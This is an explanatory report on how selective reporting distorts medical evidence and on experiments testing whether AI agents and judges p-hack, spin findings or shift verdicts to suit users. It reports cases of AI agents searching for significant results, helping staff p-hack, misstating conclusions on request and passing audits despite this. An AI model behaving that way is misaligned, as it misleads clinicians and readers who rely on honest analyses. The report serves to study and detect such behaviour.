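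Language models that act as judges seem to have the same weakness. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) cites earlier work in which such judges penalised expressions of uncertainty. Its own experiments tested judges that could inspect the evidence. One judge confirmed that a program had copied all 200 rows of a database, but still marked it as a failure after reading a false assessment attributed to an expert. Giving a judge the trial reports along with the summary may therefore not be enough to keep it accurate.

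None of these studies tested medical summaries, and none tested whether judges prefer positive findings to negative ones. A preference for firm statements would favour both "the drug reduces risk" and "the drug has no effect" over "the evidence is unclear", which is often the correct conclusion. Polzak and colleagues found that language models already avoid that conclusion when they write, so a judge that also avoided it would make the problem worse. A direct test would be fairly easy. Researchers could give a judge several versions of an accurate Cochrane summary that differ only in direction and firmness, and see which it chooses.

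### When selection and voting help

There is a strong case for selection when the selector is accurate. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly is always optimal for best-of-n selection. No real reward model is that accurate, but a selector can be far from perfect and still be useful. If the selector in the 30% example passed only 2% of incorrect drafts, 94% of the drafts it passed would be correct.

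But a selector's performance on one task is a poor guide to its performance on another. Iyengar tested a score that combines the verdicts of many judges and reward models. On MATH-500, the highest-scoring answer was correct 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% when judges accepted or rejected each answer. On GPQA, it was correct only about 43% of the time, less often than with a single judgement per answer. Good results in mathematics don't show that a selector will work for medical summaries, so a team would need to test it on reviews with known answers.

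Majority voting does not use scores. The program groups drafts by conclusion and keeps one from the largest group. This protects well against rare errors. If 5% of drafts contain the false claim that the heart drug works, the chance that most of five drafts contain it is about 0.1%, and with 21 drafts it is about one in a billion. The judge that gave decisive prose higher scores would have chosen a draft with the false claim in about two-thirds of 21-draft searches.

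When most drafts share an error, voting makes it more likely to appear in the result. If 60% of drafts are wrong in the same way, the majority is wrong 68% of the time with five drafts and 83% with 21. Such errors limit how much voting can help. In an example Iyengar reports, Llama 3 8B solved the average problem from a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time. Voting raised this to about 43%, where it stayed however many answers the model wrote, although 98% of the problems had at least one correct answer among the samples. In medical summaries, voting would remove a claim that appears in only a few drafts but keep a mistake that appears in most, such as reading three non-significant trials as proof of no effect.

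## How has selective reporting distorted medical evidence before?

People selected favourable medical results long before language models could write summaries, and researchers have measured how much it matters. A trial team can choose which outcomes to publish, a reviewer can choose which published numbers to pool, and an author can choose how to word the conclusion. Choosing among AI-generated drafts is most like choosing the wording, but the other two choices show what could happen when a model also carries out the analysis.

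### Publishing the outcomes that worked

A clinical trial usually measures several outcomes, and researchers can define each in several ways. Li, Mayo-Wilson and colleagues (2018), in *Caveat emptor*, divide an outcome into five parts: the domain (such as pain), the measuring tool, the time point, the way of expressing each patient's result, and the way of combining patients' results (such as a mean or the share who improved). They cite a Pfizer study of celecoxib for knee arthritis, whose investigators found that one definition of a "responder", a patient with 20% less pain or 10% better activity, gave much larger differences from placebo than pain scores alone.

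Selective outcome reporting means publishing some outcomes and leaving out others because of their results. Prieto, Ucci and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, describe a reanalysis of one trial under eight definitions of bleeding. The odds ratio ranged from 0.23 to 0.94, where 1 means no difference, and the p-value ranged from below 0.001 to 0.89. The reanalysis showed that the choice of definition could determine the trial's conclusion, though not that the trial's own team had picked its definition because of the result.

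Researchers look for selection by comparing a published paper with the plan that the trial team entered in a public registry. Prieto and colleagues estimate that the main outcomes differ in about a third of trials, while *Managing the incidence of selective reporting bias* gives a range of 40% to 62%. A difference can be innocent, such as when the team changed the outcome before seeing any results, so the direction of the changes is more informative. In a 2009 study that Prieto and colleagues cite, 19 of the 23 changes that the researchers could assess favoured a significant result.

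Studies with larger samples have found lower shares. Among trials in high-impact journals, 54 of 82 changes with a known p-value favoured significance. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* found such a change in 32 of 56 papers on gastroenterology trials. In 15 of those 32, the authors had dropped a non-significant outcome, and in 13 they had added a significant one. *Dissemination and outcome reporting bias in clinical malaria intervention trials* found that 222 of 466 publications departed at least partly from their registered main outcomes, but only four gave specific reasons.

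The ORBIT study, by Kirkham and colleagues, measured how selective reporting affects systematic reviews. They classified missing outcomes in the trials behind a large set of Cochrane reviews. According to *Assessing the potential for outcome reporting bias in a review*, they suspected selective reporting in at least one trial in more than a third of the reviews. They then adjusted 42 statistically significant meta-analyses for the suspected bias. *Assessment of outcome reporting bias in studies included in Campbell systematic reviews* reports that eight lost their significance and 11 had overestimated the effect by 20% or more. These figures are rough because any such adjustment requires assumptions about unpublished results.

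A careful summary cannot correct for unfavourable outcomes that trial reports leave out. Twenty accurate drafts will all repeat the inflated effect, and a selector that checks them against the pooled estimate will approve them all.

### Many meta-analyses of the same trials

Reviewers can also choose which result to use when a trial reports the same outcome at several times or on several scales. In *Multiplicity of data in trial reports and the reliability of meta-analyses*, Tendal, Nüesch and colleagues measured how much this choice could affect the results of 19 Cochrane meta-analyses covering 83 trials. They extracted every result that each review's protocol allowed. A computer then picked one result per trial at random and pooled them, repeating this 10,000 times for each meta-analysis.

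In 18 of the 19 meta-analyses, at least one trial offered a choice of data. The median gap between the smallest and largest pooled effects was 0.40 standard deviations, and the widest was 0.91. The choice of data alone could therefore often create or remove a small effect. In one review of drugs for anxiety, changing only the time points moved the pooled effect from a large benefit (−0.76) to almost nothing (0.05).

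The protocols did little to prevent this. None stated which scale to prefer, and only one specified the time point precisely enough to leave reviewers no choice. The extremes come from 10,000 random draws, so a reviewer who chose data without regard to the results would rarely get one. But a reviewer who wanted an extreme result could pick the most favourable number from each trial.

Li and colleagues found even more room for choice in 21 trials of gabapentin for nerve pain. They gathered 74 reports, including conference abstracts and documents from the US drug regulator. They found 119 definitions of pain intensity at around eight weeks, and 287 results when they also counted different patient groups and ways of handling missing data. They calculated that these could be combined into 34 trillion possible meta-analyses. Pooling the largest estimate from each trial could lead to a different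 conclusion about whether gabapentin works than pooling the smallest, with confidence intervals that did not overlap.

Reviewers also decide which trials to include. Palpacuer, Hammas and colleagues studied a dispute over two drugs for alcohol problems, nalmefene and naltrexone, in *Vibration of effects from diverse inclusion/exclusion criteria and analytical choices* (2019). No trial had compared the two drugs directly, so reviewers had to compare them indirectly, using each drug's results against placebo. One such meta-analysis, funded by nalmefene's manufacturer, Lundbeck, compared subgroups of patients from the nalmefene trials with all the patients in the naltrexone trials and found nalmefene better. Another, by Palpacuer's own team, found no significant difference.

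The researchers listed 12 decisions that a reviewer might make, such as whether to include unpublished trials, trials shorter than 12 weeks or trials in only one sex. Ten decisions had two options and two had three, which gives

$$2^{10}\times 3^2 = 9{,}216$$

ways to do the analysis. They ran all of them on the same nine nalmefene and 51 naltrexone trials.

| Result | Meta-analyses | Share |
|---|---|---|
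| Nalmefene significantly better | 425 | 4.6% |
| No significant difference | 8,175 | 88.7% |
| Naltrexone significantly better | 616 | 6.7% |

These shares work like the reporting share of a model's drafts. Someone who drew analyses at random would need 64 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one that significantly favoured nalmefene, and 44 to have the same chance of finding one that significantly favoured naltrexone. Selecting either one would make the result itself false, as well as the report of it.

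Some of the 9,216 analyses are less sensible than others because they assumed a single true effect even though the trials' results varied considerably. Removing these barely changed the range of results. Indirect comparisons probably leave more room for choice than ordinary meta-analyses, since the reviewer selects two sets of trials instead of one, so the shares may not apply elsewhere.

### Do reviewers choose the favourable numbers?

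Reviewers may have the opportunity to select results without using it. In Tendal and colleagues' sample, 12 of the 19 published results were more favourable than the middle of the simulated ones, which could easily be chance (p = 0.49).

Page, Forbes and colleagues, in *Investigation of bias in meta-analyses due to selective inclusion*, tested directly whether reviewers tend to choose favourable estimates. They ranked all the eligible estimates in each trial from least to most favourable and checked where the reviewers' choice fell. Their index would be 1 if reviewers always chose the most favourable estimate, 0 if they always chose the least favourable and about 0.5 if they chose without regard to the result. Across 31 reviews with 250 trials, it was 0.57 (95% CI 0.50 to 0.63). This is at most a slight lean towards favourable estimates, and it made no important difference to the pooled effects.

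Kanukula, McKenzie and colleagues (2022), in *Investigation of bias due to selective inclusion of study effect estimates*, repeated the test on 39 reviews of diet and health and found an index of 0.49 (0.42 to 0.55). Reviewers in these samples seem to have behaved fairly well on average, though an average could hide a few who did not. The index covers only the choice of numbers within a trial, so it would not detect a reviewer who left out inconvenient trials, or one who compared a subgroup from one drug's trials with all participants in the other drug's trials.

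These results are less reassuring when a model can be run many times. Suppose a model makes each choice without regard to the result, so that a single run would score 0.5 on the index. If somebody runs it 50 times and publishes only the most favourable analysis, the published result will be biased even though no individual run was. The person may not think of this as cheating, but *A Note on Cherry-Picking in Meta-Analyses* points out that picking a subset of studies invalidates the p-value whether or not the analyst meant to mislead.

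### Spin and its effect on readers

Spin is wording that makes a result look more favourable than the data justify. Authors might, for example, stress a statistically significant secondary outcome, or write that a drug was "at least as effective" when the trial failed to show it was better. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* examined 93 trials whose main results were not statistically significant and found spin in 57% of the abstracts and 67% of the main texts.

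Boutron and colleagues tested the effect of spin in a randomised trial, *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014). They took real abstracts of cancer trials that had non-significant main results and spin in the conclusions, and rewrote them without the spin. Half of the 300 clinicians assessed an original abstract and half assessed a rewritten one. On a scale from 0 to 10, those who saw spin rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial (95% CI 0.07 to 1.35). They did so even though they also rated the trial as less rigorous, which suggests that some of them may have sensed a problem. The interval is wide, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate.

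In *Influence of the statistical significance of results and spin on readers' interpretation*, Jankowski, Boutron and Clarke (2022) found a much larger effect using an invented trial of two drugs for back pain. All readers were told that the first drug reduced disability by 1.31 points more than the second, but the p-value was 0.06 in some versions and 0.04 in others. Readers then rated how strongly they agreed that the first drug was better, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree).

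| Version of the abstract | Median agreement |
|---|---|
| p = 0.06, no spin | 1 |
| p = 0.06, with spin | 6 |
| p = 0.04, no spin | 7 |
| p = 0.04, with spin | 7 |

Spin persuaded readers almost as much as statistical significance did. Significance mattered far more than it should have, because the two p-values represent nearly identical evidence. Selecting summaries that contain the words "significant effect" therefore favours the wording most likely to persuade these readers. But 81% of the 297 participants were students, and all participants judged versions of a single abstract. The version with spin also added favourable subgroup results, so readers were not responding to wording alone.

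Spin may do less harm when readers can easily see the main result. In a randomised survey of 622 Japanese primary care physicians, overstated conclusions did not significantly change ratings of benefit (a difference of 0.07 points out of 10) when the abstracts stated the main result clearly. A favourable summary that also gives the pooled estimate and its interval would probably mislead fewer clinicians than one that gives only a verdict.

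Much less is known about how spin affects treatment. The systematic review *'Spin' in published biomedical literature* found that only two of 35 reports had examined spin's effect on readers' interpretation, and only one of those had looked at actual decisions.

### Language models react more strongly than clinicians

Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, gave 22 language models Boutron's abstracts, 30 with spin and 30 rewritten without it, and asked the same questions the clinicians had answered. Generic labels replaced the treatments' names. Spin raised the models' ratings of benefit by an average of 3.38 points, almost five times the 0.71 for clinicians. It affected every model more than it had affected the clinicians.

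Many of the models could recognise spin when asked to look for it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 97% of the abstracts correctly, and the models averaged 67%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. But even the models that were good at spotting spin gave higher ratings when it was present.

Some of this reaction is reasonable. In one of the researchers' examples, about a test used alongside colposcopy (an examination of the cervix), the passage with spin reports a significant improvement in one group of women, while the rewritten passage reports no significant difference overall. GPT-4o Mini gave the first passage 7 out of 10 and the second 3. A reader who sees only the first passage cannot fully correct for the missing overall result. But the clinicians faced the same difficulty, and their ratings moved much less.

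The researchers also had each model rewrite the abstracts in plain language at a ten-year-old's reading level. Three models rated the treatments from these summaries alone. Treatments scored between 2.47 and 4.32 points higher when the summarized abstract had spin, depending on which model rated them, which is close to the gap for the abstracts themselves. These ratings suggest that the summaries kept the spin. No patients or other lay readers rated the summaries, so the effect on them could be smaller.

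In a second test, GPT-4o removed the spin from 150 abstracts in orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research. Ratings of benefit differed by 1.99 points, in the same direction as before, but this test included no clinicians for comparison. Both tests used models from 2023 and 2024 that are now obsolete, so current models may react less to spin.

Prompting can also help. When Yun and colleagues told the models to decide whether an abstract contained spin before rating the treatment, the gap on the cancer abstracts fell from 3.38 to 1.14 points. The same prompt helped less on the second set.

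These results suggest how one selected summary could affect later reviews. Suppose the seller of the invented heart drug publishes the draft claiming that it "reduces risk". A model preparing a new review might read that article alongside the six trial reports and become more likely to repeat the claim. The reporting share would then rise, and the next person looking for a favourable draft would need fewer attempts. This chain is speculative, because the experiments used human-written abstracts of single trials and did not test whether a model would detect that the article contradicts the trials.

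### What is new about choosing among drafts

The older forms of selection differ from draft selection in cost, in what they leave behind and in whether they alter the evidence.

| Form of selection | Cost of another attempt | What others can check | Changes the numbers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective outcome reporting | A new analysis of a finished trial | The registered plan, if there is one | Yes, some results go missing |
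| Selective inclusion in a meta-analysis | A new calculation, once the team has extracted the data | The protocol and the trial reports | Yes, the pooled estimate changes |
| Spin | Rewriting a few sentences | The results section | No |
| Choosing among drafts | A few hundred words of model output | The trial reports, but rarely the rejected drafts | No, unless the model also does the analysis |

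Even without language models, Palpacuer and colleagues could run thousands of meta-analyses with ordinary software once they had found the trials and extracted the data by hand. Language models reduce the work of finding trials and extracting data, so another run can start from a new selection of trials. AI agents can also choose among statistical analyses.

An author who wants to claim that the heart drug "reduces risk" can type the sentence without generating 59 drafts. But with sampling, the author could truthfully say that an AI system summarised the trials in response to a neutral prompt, and some readers would take this as a sign of impartiality.

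Selective reporting by people or software can distort evidence even without any intent to mislead. A reviewer may sincerely believe that the most favourable time point is also the most relevant, but that reviewer has at least seen the other results. When a program generates twenty drafts and a judge that favours firm wording picks one, the cautious drafts may disappear before anyone reads them.

Researchers could study selective reporting because they had records to compare: papers with registered plans, and pooled estimates with the underlying trial reports. A rejected AI-generated draft usually leaves no public record. Registering a protocol does not solve this by itself, because a protocol can specify the outcomes and the statistical method without limiting how many times a model writes the conclusion.

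In one respect, choosing among AI-generated summaries does less damage than selective reporting of trial outcomes, because readers can still check the chosen summary against the trials. When a trial team leaves out an outcome, people outside the team may never see it.

### No documented case

None of the studies cited so far documents a published medical review or guideline whose AI-written conclusion somebody chose from many drafts, and none followed a selected summary from the model to a reader's treatment decision. The harm is inferred from separate experiments and arithmetic rather than observed.

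The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring, because a published paper shows one conclusion and would look the same whether the model had written one draft or a hundred. Proof would probably have to come from saved prompts and outputs, or from someone who saw the choice being made.

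## Do AI systems search for significant results when they analyse data?

Unlike readers of a published paper, an experimenter can record every analysis that an AI system runs, including those it leaves out of its report. Several teams have done this, mostly with data from politics, economics and finance. They studied choices among labels or statistical analyses, not among finished summaries. Their results differ on how readily AI systems p-hack, that is, try analyses until one is significant and report that one.

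### Different answers without any pressure

Analyses vary even when nobody wants a particular result. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) gave six models twelve years of records on public appointments in New Brunswick, Canada. The models had to write code that identified reappointed officials, calculated each department's reappointment rate and tested whether that rate depended on the number of appointments. The researchers ran the task 480 times, ten for each combination of model, prompting style and temperature.

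Attempts with identical settings often gave different slopes, some positive and some negative. The differences came mainly from how the code prepared the data, such as how it sorted records or handled missing names. Most attempts showed no significant relationship, which matched a human analyst's result, but a few gave t-statistics large enough to suggest one. The models could not have searched for these results, because they wrote their code without seeing any. But a person who wanted to find a relationship could have kept one of those few attempts and discarded the rest.

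### When a model supplies the data

Researchers also use language models to label texts, and then run ordinary statistics on the labels. For example, to test whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, they might have a model classify every passage. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) repeated 37 such labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and several wordings of each prompt. It used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses.

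They distinguish the risk of a wrong conclusion from its feasibility. Let $\phi$ be one reasonable configuration, meaning a choice of model, prompt and settings, and let $L(\phi)$ be 1 if it leads to a wrong conclusion and 0 if it does not. Then

$$\text{risk} = \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[L(\phi)\right], \qquad \text{feasibility} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } L(\phi)=1 \text{ for at least one } \phi\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

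Risk is the chance that an honest researcher gets a false positive after picking one configuration without knowing what result it will give. Feasibility is whether someone can get a false positive by trying every configuration and keeping the result they like. If three of 90 configurations give a false positive, the risk is about 3%, but someone who tries all 90 is certain to find one. The reporting share and the chance of at least one hit differ in the same way.

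For 94.4% of hypotheses with no true effect, at least one configuration produced a significant one. When there was a true effect, at least one configuration failed to detect it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one found a significant effect in the opposite direction in 68.3%. A single configuration gave the wrong conclusion less often, but still did so for about 31% of hypotheses with the best models and about 50% with the smallest.

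An honest researcher who relied on these models would more often miss a real difference than report a false one. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for classifying ideology, and it approached 70% for hypotheses with p-values near 0.05. That last figure overstates the problem, because a change in p-value from 0.06 to 0.04 counts as a wrong conclusion even though the evidence has hardly changed.

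This study treated the result from human labels as the truth. A hypothesis counted as having no effect if it was not significant with those labels, so some of these hypotheses may describe real effects that the sample was too small to detect. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and Baumann and colleagues found that more capable models produced fewer wrong conclusions. But the gap between risk and feasibility would remain with better models, because someone who can try every configuration needs only one whose errors produce the result they want.

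Human labels gave the best protection against false positives. When researchers used only 100 human labels and no model labels, the false-positive rate was around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when they mixed human and model labels without a statistical correction. The corrections reduced false positives to the intended level, but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points.

The 2023 procedure for medical summaries uses RobotReviewer's labels to set its target, so someone who wanted a different target could try other classifiers until the majority label changed.

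*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) describes a hypothetical researcher who wants to show that a dietary intervention works and asks a model which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories. The diaries were real and came from people who had received no intervention, so the second day should have had fewer calories about half the time. The team tried 11 configurations on 20 models and counted a configuration as successful if the model chose the second day in at least 53 of 100 diaries. In about 73% of cases, a configuration that succeeded with one model failed with the next model released.

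This may show only that the threshold of 53 out of 100 was low. A model that guessed at random would reach it about 31% of the time, so 69% of its successes would fail to recur by chance alone. A statistically significant result would have needed at least 59. The experiment supports the claim that small false effects are easy to find more strongly than the claim that researchers can manipulate some models more easily than others.

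### Do agents favour significance without being asked?

An AI agent that writes code, reads the output and decides what to try next can search for significant results by itself, whereas in the labelling studies a person does the searching. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, gave four agents datasets containing simulated monthly stock returns and eight possible predictors. Each agent could test many forecasting models before judging whether its best one would beat the historical average. In 110 of the datasets, nothing predicted returns.

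Agents using Claude Opus 5.5 still claimed success in 34% of those datasets, compared with 16% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 44% for GPT-6.1 Terra and 35% for the older Qwen3-32B. A standard test that corrected for the number of predictors gave a false positive in 8%. The agents chose a loose standard of evidence, but they broke no rule, because the instructions set no significance level.

Adding one sentence to the instructions for the three commercial agents reduced false positives to between 0% and 3%. The sentence told them to claim success only if they could reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level, taking into account every model they had tried. Detection of real but weak signals also fell, from 74% to 45% for Opus, from 59% to 6% for Sol and from 71% to 15% for Terra. An agent may therefore have a low false positive rate because it rarely claims success.

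Gunsilius and colleagues found a more direct sign of searching when agents reanalysed a well-known study of minimum wages and employment. The agents could measure employment in several ways, and they chose a given option between 2 and 12.6 times as often when it produced the most significant result. Their reported p-values also clustered just below 0.05.

### What a stated belief can do

Users often tell an assistant what they expect to find. Liu tested the effect of this by adding a sentence about earlier research to otherwise identical instructions. Opus claimed success in 32% of datasets when told that prediction was very unlikely to work, and in 61% when told that earlier research had found a real signal. Terra's figures were 34% and 87%. Some of this increase is defensible, because an analyst with good reason to expect an effect should need less new evidence to believe in it. But the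 encouraging sentence also led to more claims of success in datasets with no signal.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, followed the process step by step. Their questions included whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. They gave each agent a short paragraph stating a belief and told them all to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent then ran ten rounds of ten analyses and picked one of the hundred to report.

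In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly the same results. Their results diverged as each agent chose what to try next based on what it had seen, and diverged further when it chose its final analysis. In one case, two agents studying how immigration affects support for the welfare state saw almost identical negative estimates. The agent with anti-immigration views took them as evidence of harm, while the one with pro-immigration views suspected that differences between countries had distorted them and adjusted for those differences. Either response would look reasonable in a published paper.

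On that question, the gap between the two groups of agents was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views. Part of the gap between the agents remained even after the researchers scrambled the data to remove any link between immigration and attitudes.

Reviewers had trouble detecting problems in the reports. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of them. Three statistically trained people examined each of 40 reports, and at least two of the three accepted 78% of these. The human reviewers agreed with each other only weakly, so passing their review was not a demanding standard. More importantly, they saw a description of the chosen analysis but not the 99 that the agent had rejected. A run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

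### What an instruction to find support can do

Some users go further and ask for a result. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, compared the effects of five instructions on four models, using three datasets. The questions, one per dataset, were whether football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players, whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and whether people who watch more television news hold policy views closer to their declared ideology. The researchers specified which quantity to estimate, so that results could not differ merely because two runs had estimated different quantities.

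The first instruction was neutral. The second described the hypothesis as probably false, and the third described it as probably true. The last two were requests for analyses that supported the hypothesis, and the stronger of these openly encouraged p-hacking. An AI auditor then read the full record of each run and removed runs with invented results, serious faults or missing output, which left 3,303 of the 4,946 runs.

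Even among these, the share of runs supporting the hypothesis differed between the sceptical instruction and the strongest request for support by 34 percentage points for television news and 66 for programmers. Under the strongest request, models more often discarded outliers in the programming data, ignored survey weights in the television data, and used less cautious standard errors in the football data.

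The auditor caught some of the searching. It removed 57% of runs under the strongest request and 23% under the neutral instruction, and the rejected runs that had sought confirmation contained more searches made after seeing results. But the auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the four analysts. Two of the researchers checked a sample of its decisions and found no major disagreements. Some models also recalled the published answer for the football data instead of calculating one, because the results were so well known.

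These figures compare two extremes, one of which was an explicit request for p-hacking. They show that models will often carry out such a request in ways that pass an audit, but they don't measure how far an ordinary user's preferences would shift a result.

### Refusals and everyday use

AI systems showed more resistance in other experiments. In *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (2026), Asher, Malzahn and colleagues ran 640 sessions in which coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI analysed data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect. The researchers gradually increased the pressure for a significant result. *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) reports that the agents refused direct requests for such a result, treating them as scientific misconduct, and that their estimates stayed stable under ordinary prompting.

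Wording mattered here too, since the agents did search systematically for significant results in response to one version of the request. They then inflated the results more when the original study's design left an analyst more choices. Readers therefore cannot rely on a model to refuse such a search, even if it refuses some requests.

Evidence from everyday use is scarce. One account comes from Meta, which built an agent to help staff with A/B tests, experiments in which a company shows different versions of a product to randomly chosen users. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, November 2026) reports that "in a number of sessions" the agent recommended p-hacking, such as removing days with unfavourable readings. Some employees also asked the agent to help them find a significant result, and it helped them. The report doesn't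 give the number of sessions, so it shows that this behaviour occurs in practice but not how common it is.

Meta had designed the agent so that fixed code, not the language model, calculates every number it reports. This prevents invented figures but not p-hacking, because the code will correctly average whichever days the agent decides to keep. Daley and colleagues also point out that analysts' time used to limit such searches, but another comparison now takes seconds. Meta has started auditing completed sessions for searches across outcomes or time periods and for exclusions made after the results were known.

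### Do the estimates change, or only the verdict?

Asking an agent to support a hypothesis could change its estimates, or it could change only the conclusion the agent draws from them. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues distinguished these effects in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (June 2026), using data that 73 human teams had already analysed to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each analysed the data 20 times per instruction. One instruction was to select, from defensible analyses, the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

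| Agent | Instruction | Estimates significantly supporting the hypothesis | Runs concluding in its favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Neutral | 18.7% | 2 of 20 |
| Claude Code | Seek support | 26.0% | 18 of 20 |
| Codex | Neutral | 23.4% | 3 of 20 |
| Codex | Seek support | 24.7% | 5 of 20 |

Claude Code's verdicts reversed almost completely, although its estimates changed little. The rise from 18.7% to 26.0% could be real, since overlapping confidence intervals do not rule out a difference, but it is far too small to explain 16 extra verdicts. Codex's verdicts hardly changed.

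The researchers read the agents' written plans to see how this happened. Under the neutral instruction, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans contained an explicit rule for reaching a verdict, such as requiring at least four of six outcomes to be significantly negative. Half of the final conclusions quoted a rule set in advance. When Claude Code was asked for support, only two did. It seldom loosened a rule it had written. More often it wrote none, and at least 10 of the 12 plans without a rule led to a conclusion of support.

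In one run, the AI system did adopt a new rule after seeing the results, declaring the hypothesis supported because 16 of 18 main estimates pointed in the expected direction. Cochrane's handbook sometimes allows a similar count across separate trials. But these 18 estimates came from the same surveys, so they were likely to point the same way and provided much weaker evidence than 18 independent results.

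Claude Code was instructed to select favourable results, so its verdicts don't show that it would have done so unasked. Telling the agents only to hold anti-immigration views had little effect. Average estimates stayed almost the same, and supportive verdicts rose only from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex. These increases could easily be due to chance.

This seems to contradict Miao and colleagues, who found that beliefs alone shifted estimates on the same immigration question. Differences in design could partly explain the disagreement. Miao and colleagues compared two opposing beliefs and made each agent choose one analysis from a hundred. Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with neutral instructions and averaged all of an agent's estimates, which would hide a biased choice of headline result. That can't be the whole explanation, because the agents in Miao and colleagues'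 study had already diverged before they chose. The studies also used different models, and with 20 runs per instruction a modest effect would be easy to miss.

Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, report that estimates can also shift with what the user wants to show. They simulated prices at 50 hospitals, some of which had merged, and built in a known price increase. A good standard analysis would have found an average rise of about 2%. Fourteen models analysed the data for a user who asked a neutral question, said they wanted to show a price rise, or said they wanted to show none. Several of the strongest models at the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, gave much lower estimates on average when the user wanted to show no rise. The models that were most accurate when asked the neutral question were often the ones whose estimates shifted most.

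The result is hard to interpret because the researchers recorded every conclusion of "no effect" as an estimate of zero. If a model calculated a rise of 2% and then dismissed it as non-significant, the data would show a changed estimate even though only the conclusion had changed. A weak model that found no rise under the neutral question also had no rise to dismiss, so it would count as stable. The experiment shows that a stated wish can change what strong models report, but not whether it changes the calculation or the conclusion.

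### Wrong facts and slanted tone

In a September 2026 study, Balani and Panda gave one model, which they do not name, a finished table of results, so that it had nothing to calculate, and asked what the table showed. They used four tables: one with a real effect, one in which an apparent effect disappeared after adjusting for another variable, one with a well-measured absence of effect, and one with too few data to tell. The instructions asked for a neutral reading, an honest one, an extremely critical one, or the strongest case that the findings mattered. They collected 30 responses for each combination of table and instruction, 480 in total.

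A second language model compared each response with the correct interpretation. It recorded whether the factual conclusion was wrong and, separately, whether the tone was slanted. Each cell of the table below gives the figure for wrong conclusions first, then the figure for slanted tone.

| What the results show | Neutral | Extremely critical | Strongest positive case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0% / 0% | 97% / 100% | 3% / 47% |
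| Effect explained by another variable | 0% / 7% | 0% / 83% | 0% / 13% |
| No effect, enough data | 0% / 0% | 7% / 100% | 0% / 90% |
| Too few data to tell | 3% / 3% | 70% / 100% | 100% / 97% |

The model changed its tone much more often than its facts. When the data were good enough to show no effect, it almost never claimed one, even when asked for the strongest positive case, but it described the result in more favourable language 90% of the time. A classifier that checks only a summary's conclusion would pass those responses. Spin in medical abstracts works in much the same way.

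Most of the responses behind the 100% figure for thin data said that the study had shown no effect, rather than claiming a benefit, when the study was too small to show anything. The request for a positive case therefore led mostly to the common mistake of reading "not significant" as "no effect". When the request was for complete honesty, 13% of the responses to the same table still made this kind of error.

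When the effect was real, criticism distorted the facts more than encouragement did. The model cited the sample size or the suspicious regularity of the results as reasons to distrust a sound finding, though it didn't alter any numbers. A competitor might therefore find it easier to make a treatment look useless than its seller would to make it look effective, at least when the treatment works.

These percentages describe responses to four tables, all about an experiment on language models. Thirty responses to one table are weak evidence of how the model would treat another table of the same type. The judge was also a language model, and such judges can be sensitive to framing. Balani and Panda write that two combinations account for nearly all the factual errors, but in their own figures the share is about two-thirds, and most of the other errors come from extremely critical readings of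 the table that had too few data.

### The verdict on a medical result

The most useful finding for medical summaries is that the verdict is a separate step and can change while the numbers stay the same. A draft can copy the invented heart drug's pooled estimate correctly and still misstate what it means. A check therefore has to cover both the numbers and the verdict, using a rule chosen before anyone has seen the drafts.

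The rates from the immigration study probably do not apply to summaries of meta-analyses. Claude Code had dozens of estimates to weigh in that study and no fixed way to combine them, whereas a meta-analysis gives one pooled estimate and a conventional threshold, so conclusions should vary less. A model that receives only trial abstracts is more like Claude Code, because it has to draw its own overall conclusion from several results. Yun and colleagues found that repeated answers disagreed about a quarter of the time in summaries of this kind.

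Asking a model for support could also make a search much shorter. If a model gave a favourable verdict in 10% of drafts after a neutral request and in 90% after a request for support, as Claude Code did, a 95% chance of getting at least one favourable draft would require two drafts instead of 29. But a longer search with a neutral prompt avoids leaving an incriminating request for support.

None of these experiments gave a model a finished meta-analysis of clinical trials and measured how its conclusion changed with the user's wishes. Researchers could run that test with existing Cochrane reviews. They would need to include reviews with clear benefits, clear null results and wide intervals, because the errors in Balani and Panda's study depended strongly on which of these the data showed.

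## Can hidden selection be detected or corrected afterwards?

A summary selected from several outputs looks like any other, so to check for selection, a reader needs either records of how the author produced the text or a way to run the model again.

### What the paper shows and what the logs show

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much the records help in detecting hidden selection. They studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out machine-learning projects from idea to paper. Each system runs several experiments, scores them, and picks the most promising one. Good practice is to make that choice using training and validation data, and to keep the test data for one final check.

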